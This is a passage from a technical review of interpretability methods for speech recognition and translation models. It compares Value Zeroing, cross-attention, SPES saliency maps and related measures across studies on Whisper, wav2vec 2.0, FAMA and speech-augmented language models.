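The researchers then altered the inputs and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct target fell. Silencing the cue in the audio caused a large drop in the encoder-only models but made little difference to Whisper. When they replaced the written cue in Whisper's decoder with an unknown token and left the audio intact, its confidence fell sharply. So the spoken cue alone couldn't make up for the missing written one. The unknown token may also have disturbed the decoder for unrelated reasons. Replacing a different word with the same token could have tested this.

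These interventions support the main contrast shown by the value-based measures, that the encoder-only models use the spoken cue while Whisper mostly uses the written one. They don't test the scores of individual layers or show whether Value Zeroing is better than the norm-based measure.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, the text study, has more direct evidence on that. It blanked out words in BERT's input and correlated the resulting loss of confidence with each measure's scores, combined across layers.

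| Measure | Correlation, BERT as released | Correlation, BERT fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing scored highest, but a correlation of about 0.3 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. Combining the layers required attention rollout, which may have lowered all three scores.

### How far the French result reaches

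The main reason to be cautious about the failure of raw attention is that its weights were averaged over heads. Suppose a layer has 16 heads and the sentence has 10 words. If one head gives the cue 90% of its attention and the others attend evenly, the cue's average share is 15%, barely above the 10% of a uniform map. The relevant head's weights would have been a good explanation, but the average hides them. Averaging affects the value-based measures less, because heads that contribute more to the output count for more. Scoring each head separately would show how much of these measures' advantage comes from the value vectors and how much from weighting the heads. Choosing the best head and testing it would then require separate sets of sentences.

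Another limitation is that the measures were tried only on correct transcriptions. A model can get a singular noun right by defaulting to the more common spelling, without using the determiner, and such cases stay in the sample.

The cue's sound also doesn't always determine the spelling. In *ils ignorent* ("they do not know"), one of the study's examples, the plural is audible as a /z/ linking the pronoun to the verb. But before a consonant, *il* ("he") and *ils* ("they") sound the same, so the pronoun's audio doesn't show whether it is singular or plural. This could affect some of the 257 pronoun examples, but not the larger group with determiners.

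A model that uses a nearby determiner may not use other kinds of context. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) studied sounds that change to resemble their neighbours, as when "green boat" comes out as "greem boat". Like human listeners, a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser recovered the intended word more often when the neighbouring sound could explain the change, but unlike them it did not use the sentence's meaning.

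In many speech tasks, no single word determines the answer, so researchers compare explanations with human judgements instead. In *Towards Self-Attention Understanding for Automatic Articulatory Processes Analysis* (2024), Baumann, Wagner and colleagues combined attention weights with gradients in a classifier for the speech of children with cleft lip and palate. The scores matched therapists' labels fairly well for sounds with too much nasal airflow, but less well for weakly articulated ones. The researchers suggest that some labels may be missing. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a mismatch could come from the explanation, the classifier or the therapist's labels.

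### Swapping value vectors instead of zeroing them

Zeroing value vectors, like removing a whole head, produces activations that never occurred in training. It also removes everything the cue contributes, including information unrelated to number.

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, used a more natural replacement in text models. They took short biographies in which several words reveal a person's gender, and made a copy of each with the opposite gender. They then ran the original text but replaced one token's value vector, in one layer, with the corresponding vector from the copy. The score is the fall in the probability of the correct final pronoun:

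$$p_t - p_t^{\neg j}$$

The attention weights in that layer stay the same, as in Value Zeroing. But the new vector comes from a real sentence, and the score measures the effect on the model's prediction instead of on a single layer's output.

Value Zeroing and swapping mostly agreed that BERT relied mainly on the earliest gender cues and GPT-2 on the latest. They differed for GPT-2 with only two cues, where Value Zeroing scored the surname higher but swapping showed a larger effect from the first name. A surname usually reveals nothing about gender, so the swapping result is more believable. The disagreement also shows that a large change in a vector needn't affect the prediction.

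The same experiment would work well with the French homophones. Researchers could record *le livre* and *les livres*, insert the value vectors of *le* into the plural sentence, and see whether the model drops the final *s* of *livres*. They would first have to match the frames, because two recordings of a word rarely have the same length.

### Contribution scores in speech translation

Alastruey and colleagues used their norm-based scores to choose the attention windows for their speech translation models. For each layer, they averaged the contributions at each distance from the current position and set the window to cover the larger averages. In the English-to-German model, the windows for layers 4 to 12 ranged from 5 to 21 positions and left out 13% to 23% of the total contribution.

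These models translated about as well as those with full attention, so the scores are a usable guide to which weights an encoder can do without. Showing that they are a better guide than attention weights would require comparing these models with ones whose windows were chosen from the weights, or with ones whose windows had the same average size in every layer.

In the German model, the nine local layers each have a small window, but together they can carry information across 53 positions in each direction, about a third of an average input. The first three layers attend to the whole recording. So a nearly diagonal attention map in one layer doesn't mean that a frame in that layer contains only local information.

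This also affects the finding that a position's own contribution makes up about 65% of the total. The formula comes from *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), which found that each layer of text models such as BERT also preserves more than it mixes. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that the preserved vector already contains context from earlier layers. The 65% therefore describes how much of a position's vector one layer preserves, not how much of its content comes from its own stretch of sound.

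Alastruey and colleagues were surprised that the encoders for recognition and translation had similarly diagonal contributions, since translation should need more context. But they had trained the translation encoder for recognition first, so it may have kept the diagonal pattern from that training.

In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) avoided the problem of adding up layers by measuring the whole path from the input to a given layer. They removed the audio outside a window and measured how much the output changed, without retraining the model. For HuBERT, about two seconds of audio on either side were enough to recognise speech sounds almost as well as with the full recording. With the full history but only 0.4 seconds of future audio, the error rate was 12.5%, compared with 11.9%.

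Their second method measures how strongly a tiny change in each input frame affects the output. This effect fell sharply with distance, and models trained to classify words used more context than those trained to classify speech sounds. These results support the idea that speech encoders work fairly locally, and they are better evidence about existing models than results from retraining with windows.

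### Value Zeroing in newer speech models

The French study's question also applies to speech-augmented language models, because they can have the audio and a written transcript available at the same time. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that transcribes English speech and then translates it, with the speech still in its input. They used Value Zeroing to measure how much the speech contributed to the translation. They also trained two variants meant to rely more on the audio, one with many examples that had no transcript and the other with some transcripts that contained wrong words.

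To check the scores, they corrupted up to 30% of the transcript's words and measured how much translation quality fell. They also tested sentence pairs that differ only in spoken emphasis or phrasing, which a transcript doesn't show. The last column gives the percentage of pairs that the model translated correctly, with and without access to the speech.

| Training | Speech share by Value Zeroing | Effect of a corrupted transcript | Correct pairs, with and without speech |
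|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.023 | Nearly the same loss as without speech | 16.62%, 15.33% |
| Many examples without a transcript | 0.035 | Slightly smaller loss | 16.67%, 15.37% |
| Some wrong transcripts | 0.051 | Little loss | 17.65%, 15.42% |

The speech share and the behaviour rise together, which is good support for Value Zeroing, although it comes from only three models. The result also extends the finding about Whisper, since this model too relied more on written text than on sound when it was given both. Romero-Díaz and colleagues didn't compute raw attention for comparison.

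The share of 0.023 is probably too low to take literally, because it comes from adding up scores for single tokens. For small changes in direction, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle. Suppose ten similar speech tokens together turn a vector by 0.2 radians. Zeroing all ten at once gives a distance of about 0.02, but zeroing them one at a time gives ten distances of 0.0002, which add up to only 0.002. Speech spreads its information over many similar tokens, so this method understates its contribution relative to text's. Mohebbi and colleagues avoided the problem within words by zeroing all of a word's frames together.

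The choice of unit matters for other methods as well. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 nine times with different random seeds and applied four standard attribution methods, two based on gradients and two on altering the input. The nine models made almost identical predictions, but their explanations often differed in which 20% of the input they ranked as most important. Altering whole words made the explanations more consistent, though only for recognising spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words. Averaging fine-grained scores over words didn't help. Shen and colleagues didn't test Value Zeroing, but their result supports removing a whole word rather than adding up the effects of its frames. Some of the differences may be real, since models with the same predictions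 can rely on different parts of a recording.

A newer paper, *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025), also complicates the conclusion that Whisper handles context in its decoder. The researchers generated 700 spoken sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper large-v3 transcribed the more plausible word in 153 of them. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity recorded from white noise, and concluded that the bias towards the plausible word arises within the encoder. This is compatible with the French result, because the encoder may use context to identify a word's sound while the decoder determines its silent plural ending. The two studies also used different cases, since Glazer and colleagues studied errors and the French study included only correct transcriptions.

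According to *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), research on speech and audio models still relies heavily on observation without intervention. The paper replaces the audio with silence, then restores individual hidden states from the normal run to see which ones bring the answer back. Value Zeroing tests whether a layer's output changes when a word's contribution is missing, whereas restoring a state tests whether that state is enough to recover the prediction. Neither method isolates the attention weights. A restored hidden state, for example, contains everything the model has computed at that position.

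## How much does cross-attention reveal about the audio behind each word?

Cross-attention can show fairly accurately when a word occurs in a recording, but it is a weaker guide to which sounds led the model to write that word. In the most direct test so far, Papi and colleagues compared the cross-attention of several speech models with saliency maps, which they made by masking parts of the audio and measuring how the output changed. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.63. They conclude that attention captures about half of the relevant input, but a correlation doesn't measure what share of the input attention captures.

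Cross-attention weights apply to the encoder's output vectors, each of which already mixes information from different parts of the audio. An encoder can also shift information in time. Zeyer and colleagues used gradients to estimate word timings at different depths of a streaming recogniser, which transcribes while the speaker is still talking. The estimated word boundaries were on average 63 milliseconds early at the encoder's input and 274 milliseconds late at its output. If a decoder with cross-attention used such an encoder, its weights would point to the wrong moment in the audio even if they correctly showed which vectors the decoder used.

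### How SPES builds a saliency map

The true importance of each sound is unknown, so Papi and colleagues needed a reference. They chose SPES (Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation), a method that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) designed for models that generate output one token at a time. SPES first groups neighbouring spectrogram cells with similar energy into patches, at three levels of detail (400, 500 and 600 patches per second for short recordings). It then runs the model on 20,000 copies of the recording, each with about half of its patches set to zero, which is the recording's average energy after normalisation.

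For each masked copy $X_n$, SPES compares the model's probabilities for the next token with those for the intact recording $X$, keeping the earlier text the same. The change $r_n$ is the KL divergence between the two. A cell's saliency is the average change over all the copies in which SPES masked that cell:

$$S(c) = \frac{\sum_n r_n\,\big(1 - M_n(c)\big)}{\sum_n \big(1 - M_n(c)\big)}$$

Here $M_n(c)$ is 0 if copy $n$ masks cell $c$ and 1 if it doesn't.

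For example, in a recording with only two patches, A and B, masking A alone might change the output by 2.0, masking B alone by 0.2, and masking both by 2.4. If all combinations are equally common, A scores $(2.0 + 2.4)/2 = 2.2$ and B scores $(0.2 + 2.4)/2 = 1.3$. B's score is high because half of the copies that mask B also mask A. With thousands of patches, the other masked patches raise all the scores by a similar amount. The scores are therefore useful for ranking patches, but they don't give each patch's share of responsibility.

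The maps contain details that an attention weight can't show, because each weight covers all the frequencies in a frame. In recordings of the word "so", Fucci and colleagues found high saliency above 4,000 Hz, where the hiss of an "s" has its energy. For "no", they found a peak around 300 Hz, which matches the low murmur of an "n".

### Comparing attention with saliency

Papi and colleagues trained an English recogniser with 125 million parameters on about 3,000 hours of speech. They also tested the 474-million and 878-million-parameter versions of FAMA, an open model that transcribes and translates English and Italian. All three models have a Conformer encoder and a Transformer decoder. The test recordings came from European Parliament debates.

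A SPES map has 80 frequency bands and one column every 10 milliseconds, while a row of cross-attention in these models has one weight every 40 milliseconds. To compare them, the researchers kept only the highest saliency score in each 40-millisecond window. Averaging the scores instead lowered the correlation with attention from 0.57 to 0.46 on the development set, so the result depends partly on how one summarises the saliency map. The researchers also standardised the attention weights to limit the effect of attention sinks.

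The English recogniser's decoder has six layers with eight heads each. Heads in the first two layers hardly correlated with saliency, and the best of the 48 heads reached a correlation of 0.521. Averaging the eight heads of the sixth layer gave 0.588, although none of them exceeded 0.517 alone.

This gain from averaging shows that the heads aren't copies of one another, because the average of eight identical heads would correlate with saliency exactly as well as each head does. It also allows a rough estimate of how alike they are. If all $n$ heads vary equally, the correlation of their average with saliency is

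$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)/n}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the heads' mean correlation with saliency and $\rho$ is the mean correlation between two heads. In the sixth layer, $\bar r$ is 0.412, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.42. This estimate isn't in the paper, but it suggests that the heads overlap only in part. They may follow different pieces of the relevant audio, or their errors may cancel.

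For a second comparison, Papi and colleagues masked the encoder's output vectors instead of the spectrogram. The table lists the correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers.

| Task | Parameters | Correlation with input saliency | Correlation with encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English recognition | 125 million | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| English recognition | 474 million | 0.63 | 0.71 |
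| English recognition | 878 million | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| English-to-Italian translation | 474 million | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| English-to-Italian translation | 878 million | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Italian recognition | 474 million | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Italian recognition | 878 million | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Italian-to-English translation | 474 million | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Italian-to-English translation | 878 million | 0.49 | 0.63 |

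Attention correlated more strongly with input saliency for English than for Italian, which made up only 16% of FAMA's training data, and more strongly for recognition than for translation. Nearly doubling the number of parameters made little difference to the correlation.

The correlations were always higher for the encoder's output. Papi and colleagues attribute the difference to context mixing inside the encoder. That is plausible, but context mixing may be only part of the explanation, because the two saliency maps also differ in other ways. The encoder's output has no frequency axis to collapse, and the researchers masked whole vectors there instead of patches.

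More surprisingly, the correlations with encoder-output saliency stayed well below 1, even though the attention weights apply to exactly those outputs. Value vectors could be one reason, since a position with a large weight but a short value vector contributes little. The decoder's later computations could also lower the correlations. Papi and colleagues tested only the weights, but repeating the comparison with each weight multiplied by the length of its projected value vector would show how much of the gap the value vectors explain.

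### Why a correlation is not a share

According to Papi and colleagues, cross-attention accounts for 49% to 63% of input relevance and 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are the correlation coefficients between the attention and saliency maps, multiplied by 100. The usual way to turn a correlation into a share is to square it, which gives the proportion of variance in one map that a linear function of the other explains. By this measure, attention shares 24% to 40% of its variance with input saliency and 27% to 56% with encoder-output saliency.

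Even the squared correlation doesn't measure the share of relevant audio that attention covers. Suppose that 10 of 100 frames matter equally for a word and the others don't matter at all. If an attention map marks 5 of those 10 frames and no others, the correlation is 0.69. If it also marks 5 irrelevant frames, the correlation falls to 0.44, although the map still covers half of the relevant frames.

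Errors in the reference also lower the correlation. Papi and colleagues call SPES a "silver reference" because no true reference exists. If two independent SPES runs on the same recording correlated at 0.8, even a perfect explanation would correlate with either run at only about $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$. The paper doesn't report how well repeated runs agree.

However, some agreement is expected because speech and transcript run in the same order, so any two maps that roughly follow the words through a recording will correlate. A useful baseline would be a map based only on each word's start and end times, which requires no access to the model. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of the correlation reflects anything beyond timing.

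The comparison also leaves out how much each token depended on the audio. Each token's cross-attention weights sum to one, whether the token is a name or a comma. Fucci and colleagues found that audio saliency was scattered for punctuation marks and for "years", which their model often predicted from the number before it. SPES makes a separate map for the influence of earlier text. Cross-attention weights can't measure this influence, even though Whisper, for example, relies heavily on the text it has already generated.

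### Deleting the most important audio

A deletion test removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the output gets worse. Papi and colleagues set the highest-ranked audio to zero in steps of 5% and calculated the word error rate (WER) at each step, capped at 100%. The score is the area under the WER curve, which is the average WER over all steps. A higher score means the explanation ranked the important audio closer to the top. The scores below are for the English recogniser.

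| Explanation | What each step removes | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 5% of the time frames, at all frequencies | 41.2 |
| SPES reduced to time | 5% of the time frames, at all frequencies | 52.9 |
| Full SPES map | 5% of the cells in the spectrogram | 91.3 |

Attention scored 50.1 points below the full SPES map. Removing frequency from the map lowered its score by 38.4 points, so most of the gap (77%) comes from leaving out frequency, which cross-attention weights don't represent.

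Part of that difference probably comes from the test. Removing 5% of the frames silences only a few moments, whereas removing 5% of the cells can remove the most important frequencies from every word. Even the best ranking of whole frames may be unable to reach 91.3. The fairer comparison is between the first two rows, where attention is 11.7 points behind.

Even this comparison somewhat favours SPES. SPES and the deletion test both set parts of the spectrogram to zero, and Papi and colleagues used deletion scores to choose how to summarise the SPES map. They also don't report a score for a random ranking, so it's hard to judge how good 41.2 is.

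The test doesn't check whether a map highlights the right audio for each word, either. Fucci and colleagues, who adapted the test to these models, combined the maps of all tokens into one ranking per sentence because an early mistake in a transcript can cause later ones. If an explanation method swapped the maps of two words, its deletion score would stay the same.

Attention weights are much faster to obtain than SPES maps. On a single graphics processor, Papi and colleagues needed about 2.5 minutes to transcribe the English test set with their smallest model and save the attention weights. The SPES maps took about 27 hours, roughly 650 times as long. With the largest model, attention took 3 to 6.5 minutes and SPES took 6 to 8 days, depending on the language. Gradients fall in between. In Whisper large-v3, Zeyer and colleagues found that the backward passes for all tokens took more than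 11 times as long as running the model forwards.

### Finding a word in time

Developers often use cross-attention to add word timings to Whisper's transcripts. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* tested how accurate such timings can be. The medium-sized Whisper model has 384 cross-attention heads, most of which are no use for this purpose. Each head's map has a row for every token and a column for every frame. For each recording, the researchers scored all the maps by adding up the lengths of their rows and columns:

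$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} \sqrt{\sum_{t} a_{kt}^2} \;+\; \sum_{t} \sqrt{\sum_{k} a_{kt}^2}$$

Here $a_{kt}$ is the weight that token $k$ gives to frame $t$. The first sum is high when each token's weight is concentrated on a few frames. A row has a length of 1 if all its weight is on one frame, and 0.1 if the weight is spread evenly over 100 frames. The second sum is high when the weight that a frame receives comes from only a few tokens. The researchers averaged the ten highest-scoring maps and applied dynamic time warping, which finds the best path through a map while moving only forwards in time. The path gives the start and end time of each word.

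They also found that the attention maps became sharper when they fed the finished transcript back into Whisper's decoder one letter at a time, instead of in the whole words or large pieces of words it normally outputs.

The table gives F1 scores in percent. A word counts as correct if Whisper recognised it and its predicted end time is within 50 or 100 milliseconds of the reference. TIMIT is a corpus of read English sentences with phonetic transcriptions. AMI is a corpus of recorded meetings, and its reference times come from another alignment program.

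| Source of the timings | TIMIT, 50 ms | TIMIT, 100 ms | AMI, 50 ms | AMI, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's built-in selection of heads | 41.2 | 67.1 | 28.5 | 54.6 |
| All heads in the upper half of the decoder | 64.0 | 87.6 | 47.1 | 67.8 |
| Ten selected heads, letter by letter | 80.7 | 94.7 | 61.9 | 77.4 |
| Best single head for each recording, letter by letter | 90.4 | 96.3 | 75.2 | 83.1 |
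| Montreal Forced Aligner, a dedicated program | 91.0 | 98.0 | – | – |

The best single head isn't a practical option, because the researchers picked it for each recording by comparing all 384 heads with the correct boundaries. Their score never ranked this head first on TIMIT. The top-ranked head reached only 35.2% at 50 milliseconds, while averaging all 384 heads gave 42.4%. Averaging therefore helps only if most of the heads follow the words. Zeyer and colleagues also got better timings from several selected heads than from one. In Whisper-base, the smallest model they tested, the average error was 79 milliseconds with several heads and 95 with the best one.

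Attention maps do less well when the timing has to be exact. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) used three heads of a larger Whisper model, chosen for their timing, and corrected their constant lag. This method placed only 41.5% of the word boundaries in TIMIT within 20 milliseconds of the human marks, compared with 68.2% for the Montreal Forced Aligner. After training on human word boundaries, the same Whisper model placed 89.0% within 20 milliseconds, using its timestamp tokens instead of attention. The audio evidently contains more exact timing information than the attention maps provide, though the model may have learned to extract it during the extra training.

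### Why accurate timing is not an explanation

An attention map can give accurate word timings without faithfully explaining what the model did. The Montreal Forced Aligner produces excellent timings, but it has no connection to Whisper, so its output can't explain what Whisper did.

The letter-by-letter maps reflect the original prediction less directly because they come from a second run over an existing transcript. The method also selects heads whose maps look like alignments, which makes the maps more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

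Knowing where a word is in the audio also doesn't explain why the model chose it over another. If someone says "fourteen" and the system writes "forty", a perfect alignment would mark the same stretch of sound for either word. To explain the mistake, we would have to identify which part of that sound, or which earlier text, favoured "forty". SPES doesn't fully do this either, because the KL divergence reflects any change in the model's probabilities, including changes that involve neither word.

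### Improving the attention map

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, tried to make attention more faithful with a method called LEAF-X. It gives more influence to heads that concentrate on a few frames. If $H_h$ is the entropy of head $h$'s weights for a token and $T$ is the number of frames, the head's influence is

$$w_h = \left(1 - \frac{H_h}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

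The setting $\tau$ controls how much extra influence the method gives focused heads. With $\tau = 1$ and 1,500 frames, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all frames gets an influence of 0. A head that spreads it evenly over 150 frames gets 0.31, and one that spreads it evenly over 15 gets 0.63.

This step alone would also favour heads that put nearly all their weight on an attention sink. LEAF-X can correct for this by multiplying each attention weight by the size of its gradient, which reduces the contribution of weights that have little effect on the token. It then combines the layers with a form of attention rollout.

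In the last step, LEAF-X bypasses the cross-attention of one layer at a time and measures how much less likely the token becomes. If the loss rises by 0.3 for one layer, by 0.1 for another and not at all for the rest, those two layers get 75% and 25% of the influence on the final map.

Ranjan and colleagues compared LEAF-X with raw attention and several general explanation methods on Whisper large-v3 and Canary-Qwen, which joins a speech encoder to a language model. LIME masks parts of the input and fits a simple model to the changes in output. SHAP divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. SaCo combines attention with gradients. Lower deletion scores and higher overlap scores are better.

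| Method | Deletion, Whisper | Deletion, Canary-Qwen | Overlap with the word's true position, Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Without entropy weighting, LEAF-X's deletion score on Whisper was 0.57, hardly better than raw attention. Leaving out the layer test raised the score only from 0.45 to 0.48. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that deletion scores vary between runs and utterances with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07, so the benefit of the layer test could be due to chance. Raw attention's lead of 0.07 over integrated gradients could also be due to chance.

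They also ran an insertion test, which starts with masked audio and restores the highest-ranked frames first. If the explanation is good, the transcript should quickly become accurate again. This tests whether the chosen frames are enough for the model, whereas deletion tests whether it needs them. The researchers take the resulting curves as further support for LEAF-X, but not as proof that it identifies the full causes of a transcript.

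### Reconciling the two deletion tests

Raw attention did better than the established methods LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients in tests by Ranjan and colleagues, but clearly worse than SPES in tests by Papi and colleagues. These results are compatible because Ranjan and colleagues didn't test SPES.

How well a masking method works depends heavily on how it masks. When Fucci and colleagues masked single cells instead of patches, with the same number of masked copies (20,000), the deletion score for English recognition fell from 92.5 to 71.4 (higher is better). LIME's weak result is therefore little evidence against masking methods in general.

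The two studies also used different measures. Papi and colleagues used the WER of whole sentences, while Ranjan and colleagues used the drop in a single token's log-probability given the preceding text. The second test more directly addresses which audio lies behind a word, because it can detect a map that belongs to a different word.

But the numbers in their table are hard to interpret. Ranjan and colleagues rescaled every measure to a range from 0 to 1 without giving the limits they used. The limits can't be the best and worst methods in the table, because those would then score 0 and 1. So readers can't convert raw attention's 0.58 back into a fall in probability or compare it with the 41.2 that Papi and colleagues found. The paper's headline claim of 32% better faithfulness is also doubtful, because percentages on such a scale depend on where its zero lies. The direction of the scale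 is unclear too. The paper's formula measures how far the log-probability falls, which should be large for a good explanation, but the final score counts low values as good without the paper explaining the conversion.

LEAF-X also has one of raw attention's limitations, because it converts an encoder frame's position directly into a time in the recording. This assumes that the frame still represents the sound at that moment.

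### Tests on speech-augmented language models

Papi and colleagues left out speech-augmented language models, and no later study seems to have compared the attention of such a model with SPES. Zeyer and colleagues compared attention with gradients as a source of word timings in three such models. They chose the eight heads with the best timings on labelled recordings and averaged their attention from text to audio. The table gives the average error on TIMIT.

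| Model | Attention | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 53 ms | 77 ms |
| Phi-4-MM | 68 ms | 84 ms |
| Canary-Qwen | 131 ms | 90 ms |

Ranjan and colleagues report the opposite ranking for Canary-Qwen. In their test, raw attention overlapped with the words' true positions slightly better than integrated gradients did (0.62 versus 0.57). The studies used different recordings, heads and gradient methods, any of which could explain the disagreement. Both measured agreement with word boundaries, so neither shows which map is more faithful.

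Another common measure of how much a language model relies on audio is the share of its attention that the audio receives. *Listen First, Then Answer* (2026) asked audio language models questions that they couldn't answer without the recording, such as "What is the spoken text?" The models gave only a small fraction of their attention to audio, even when they answered correctly. Each token of the system prompt received over 15 times as much attention as each audio token, but the paper describes the system tokens as an attention sink, so their large weights may mean little. The paper takes the low attention to audio as a sign that correct answers may not be faithful to the recording. But a model that correctly repeats what someone said must have used the recording, so these results are better evidence that the share of attention understates how much a model relies on sound.

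Attention can still help detect hallucinations. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) trains simple classifiers to recognise invented text from the attention of every head. The classifiers use features such as the share of attention on audio compared with text already written, how evenly the attention is spread, and how similar it is from one token to the next. When a model hallucinates, its attention often stays near the beginning of the audio, which makes consecutive maps more alike. A detector can work even if the attention pattern didn't cause the error, as long as the two reliably occur together.

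*When Sounds Turn Heads* uses a stricter test than matching boundaries. The researchers move a sound to a different time in the recording and look for heads whose attention moves with it, which rules out heads that always attend to the same part of a recording. They then intervene on the remaining heads to check whether they affect the time that the model gives in its answer. The paper also points out that heads attend even to silence and that the sound in question may not occur in the recording, so a clear peak in an attention map doesn't prove that the sound is there.
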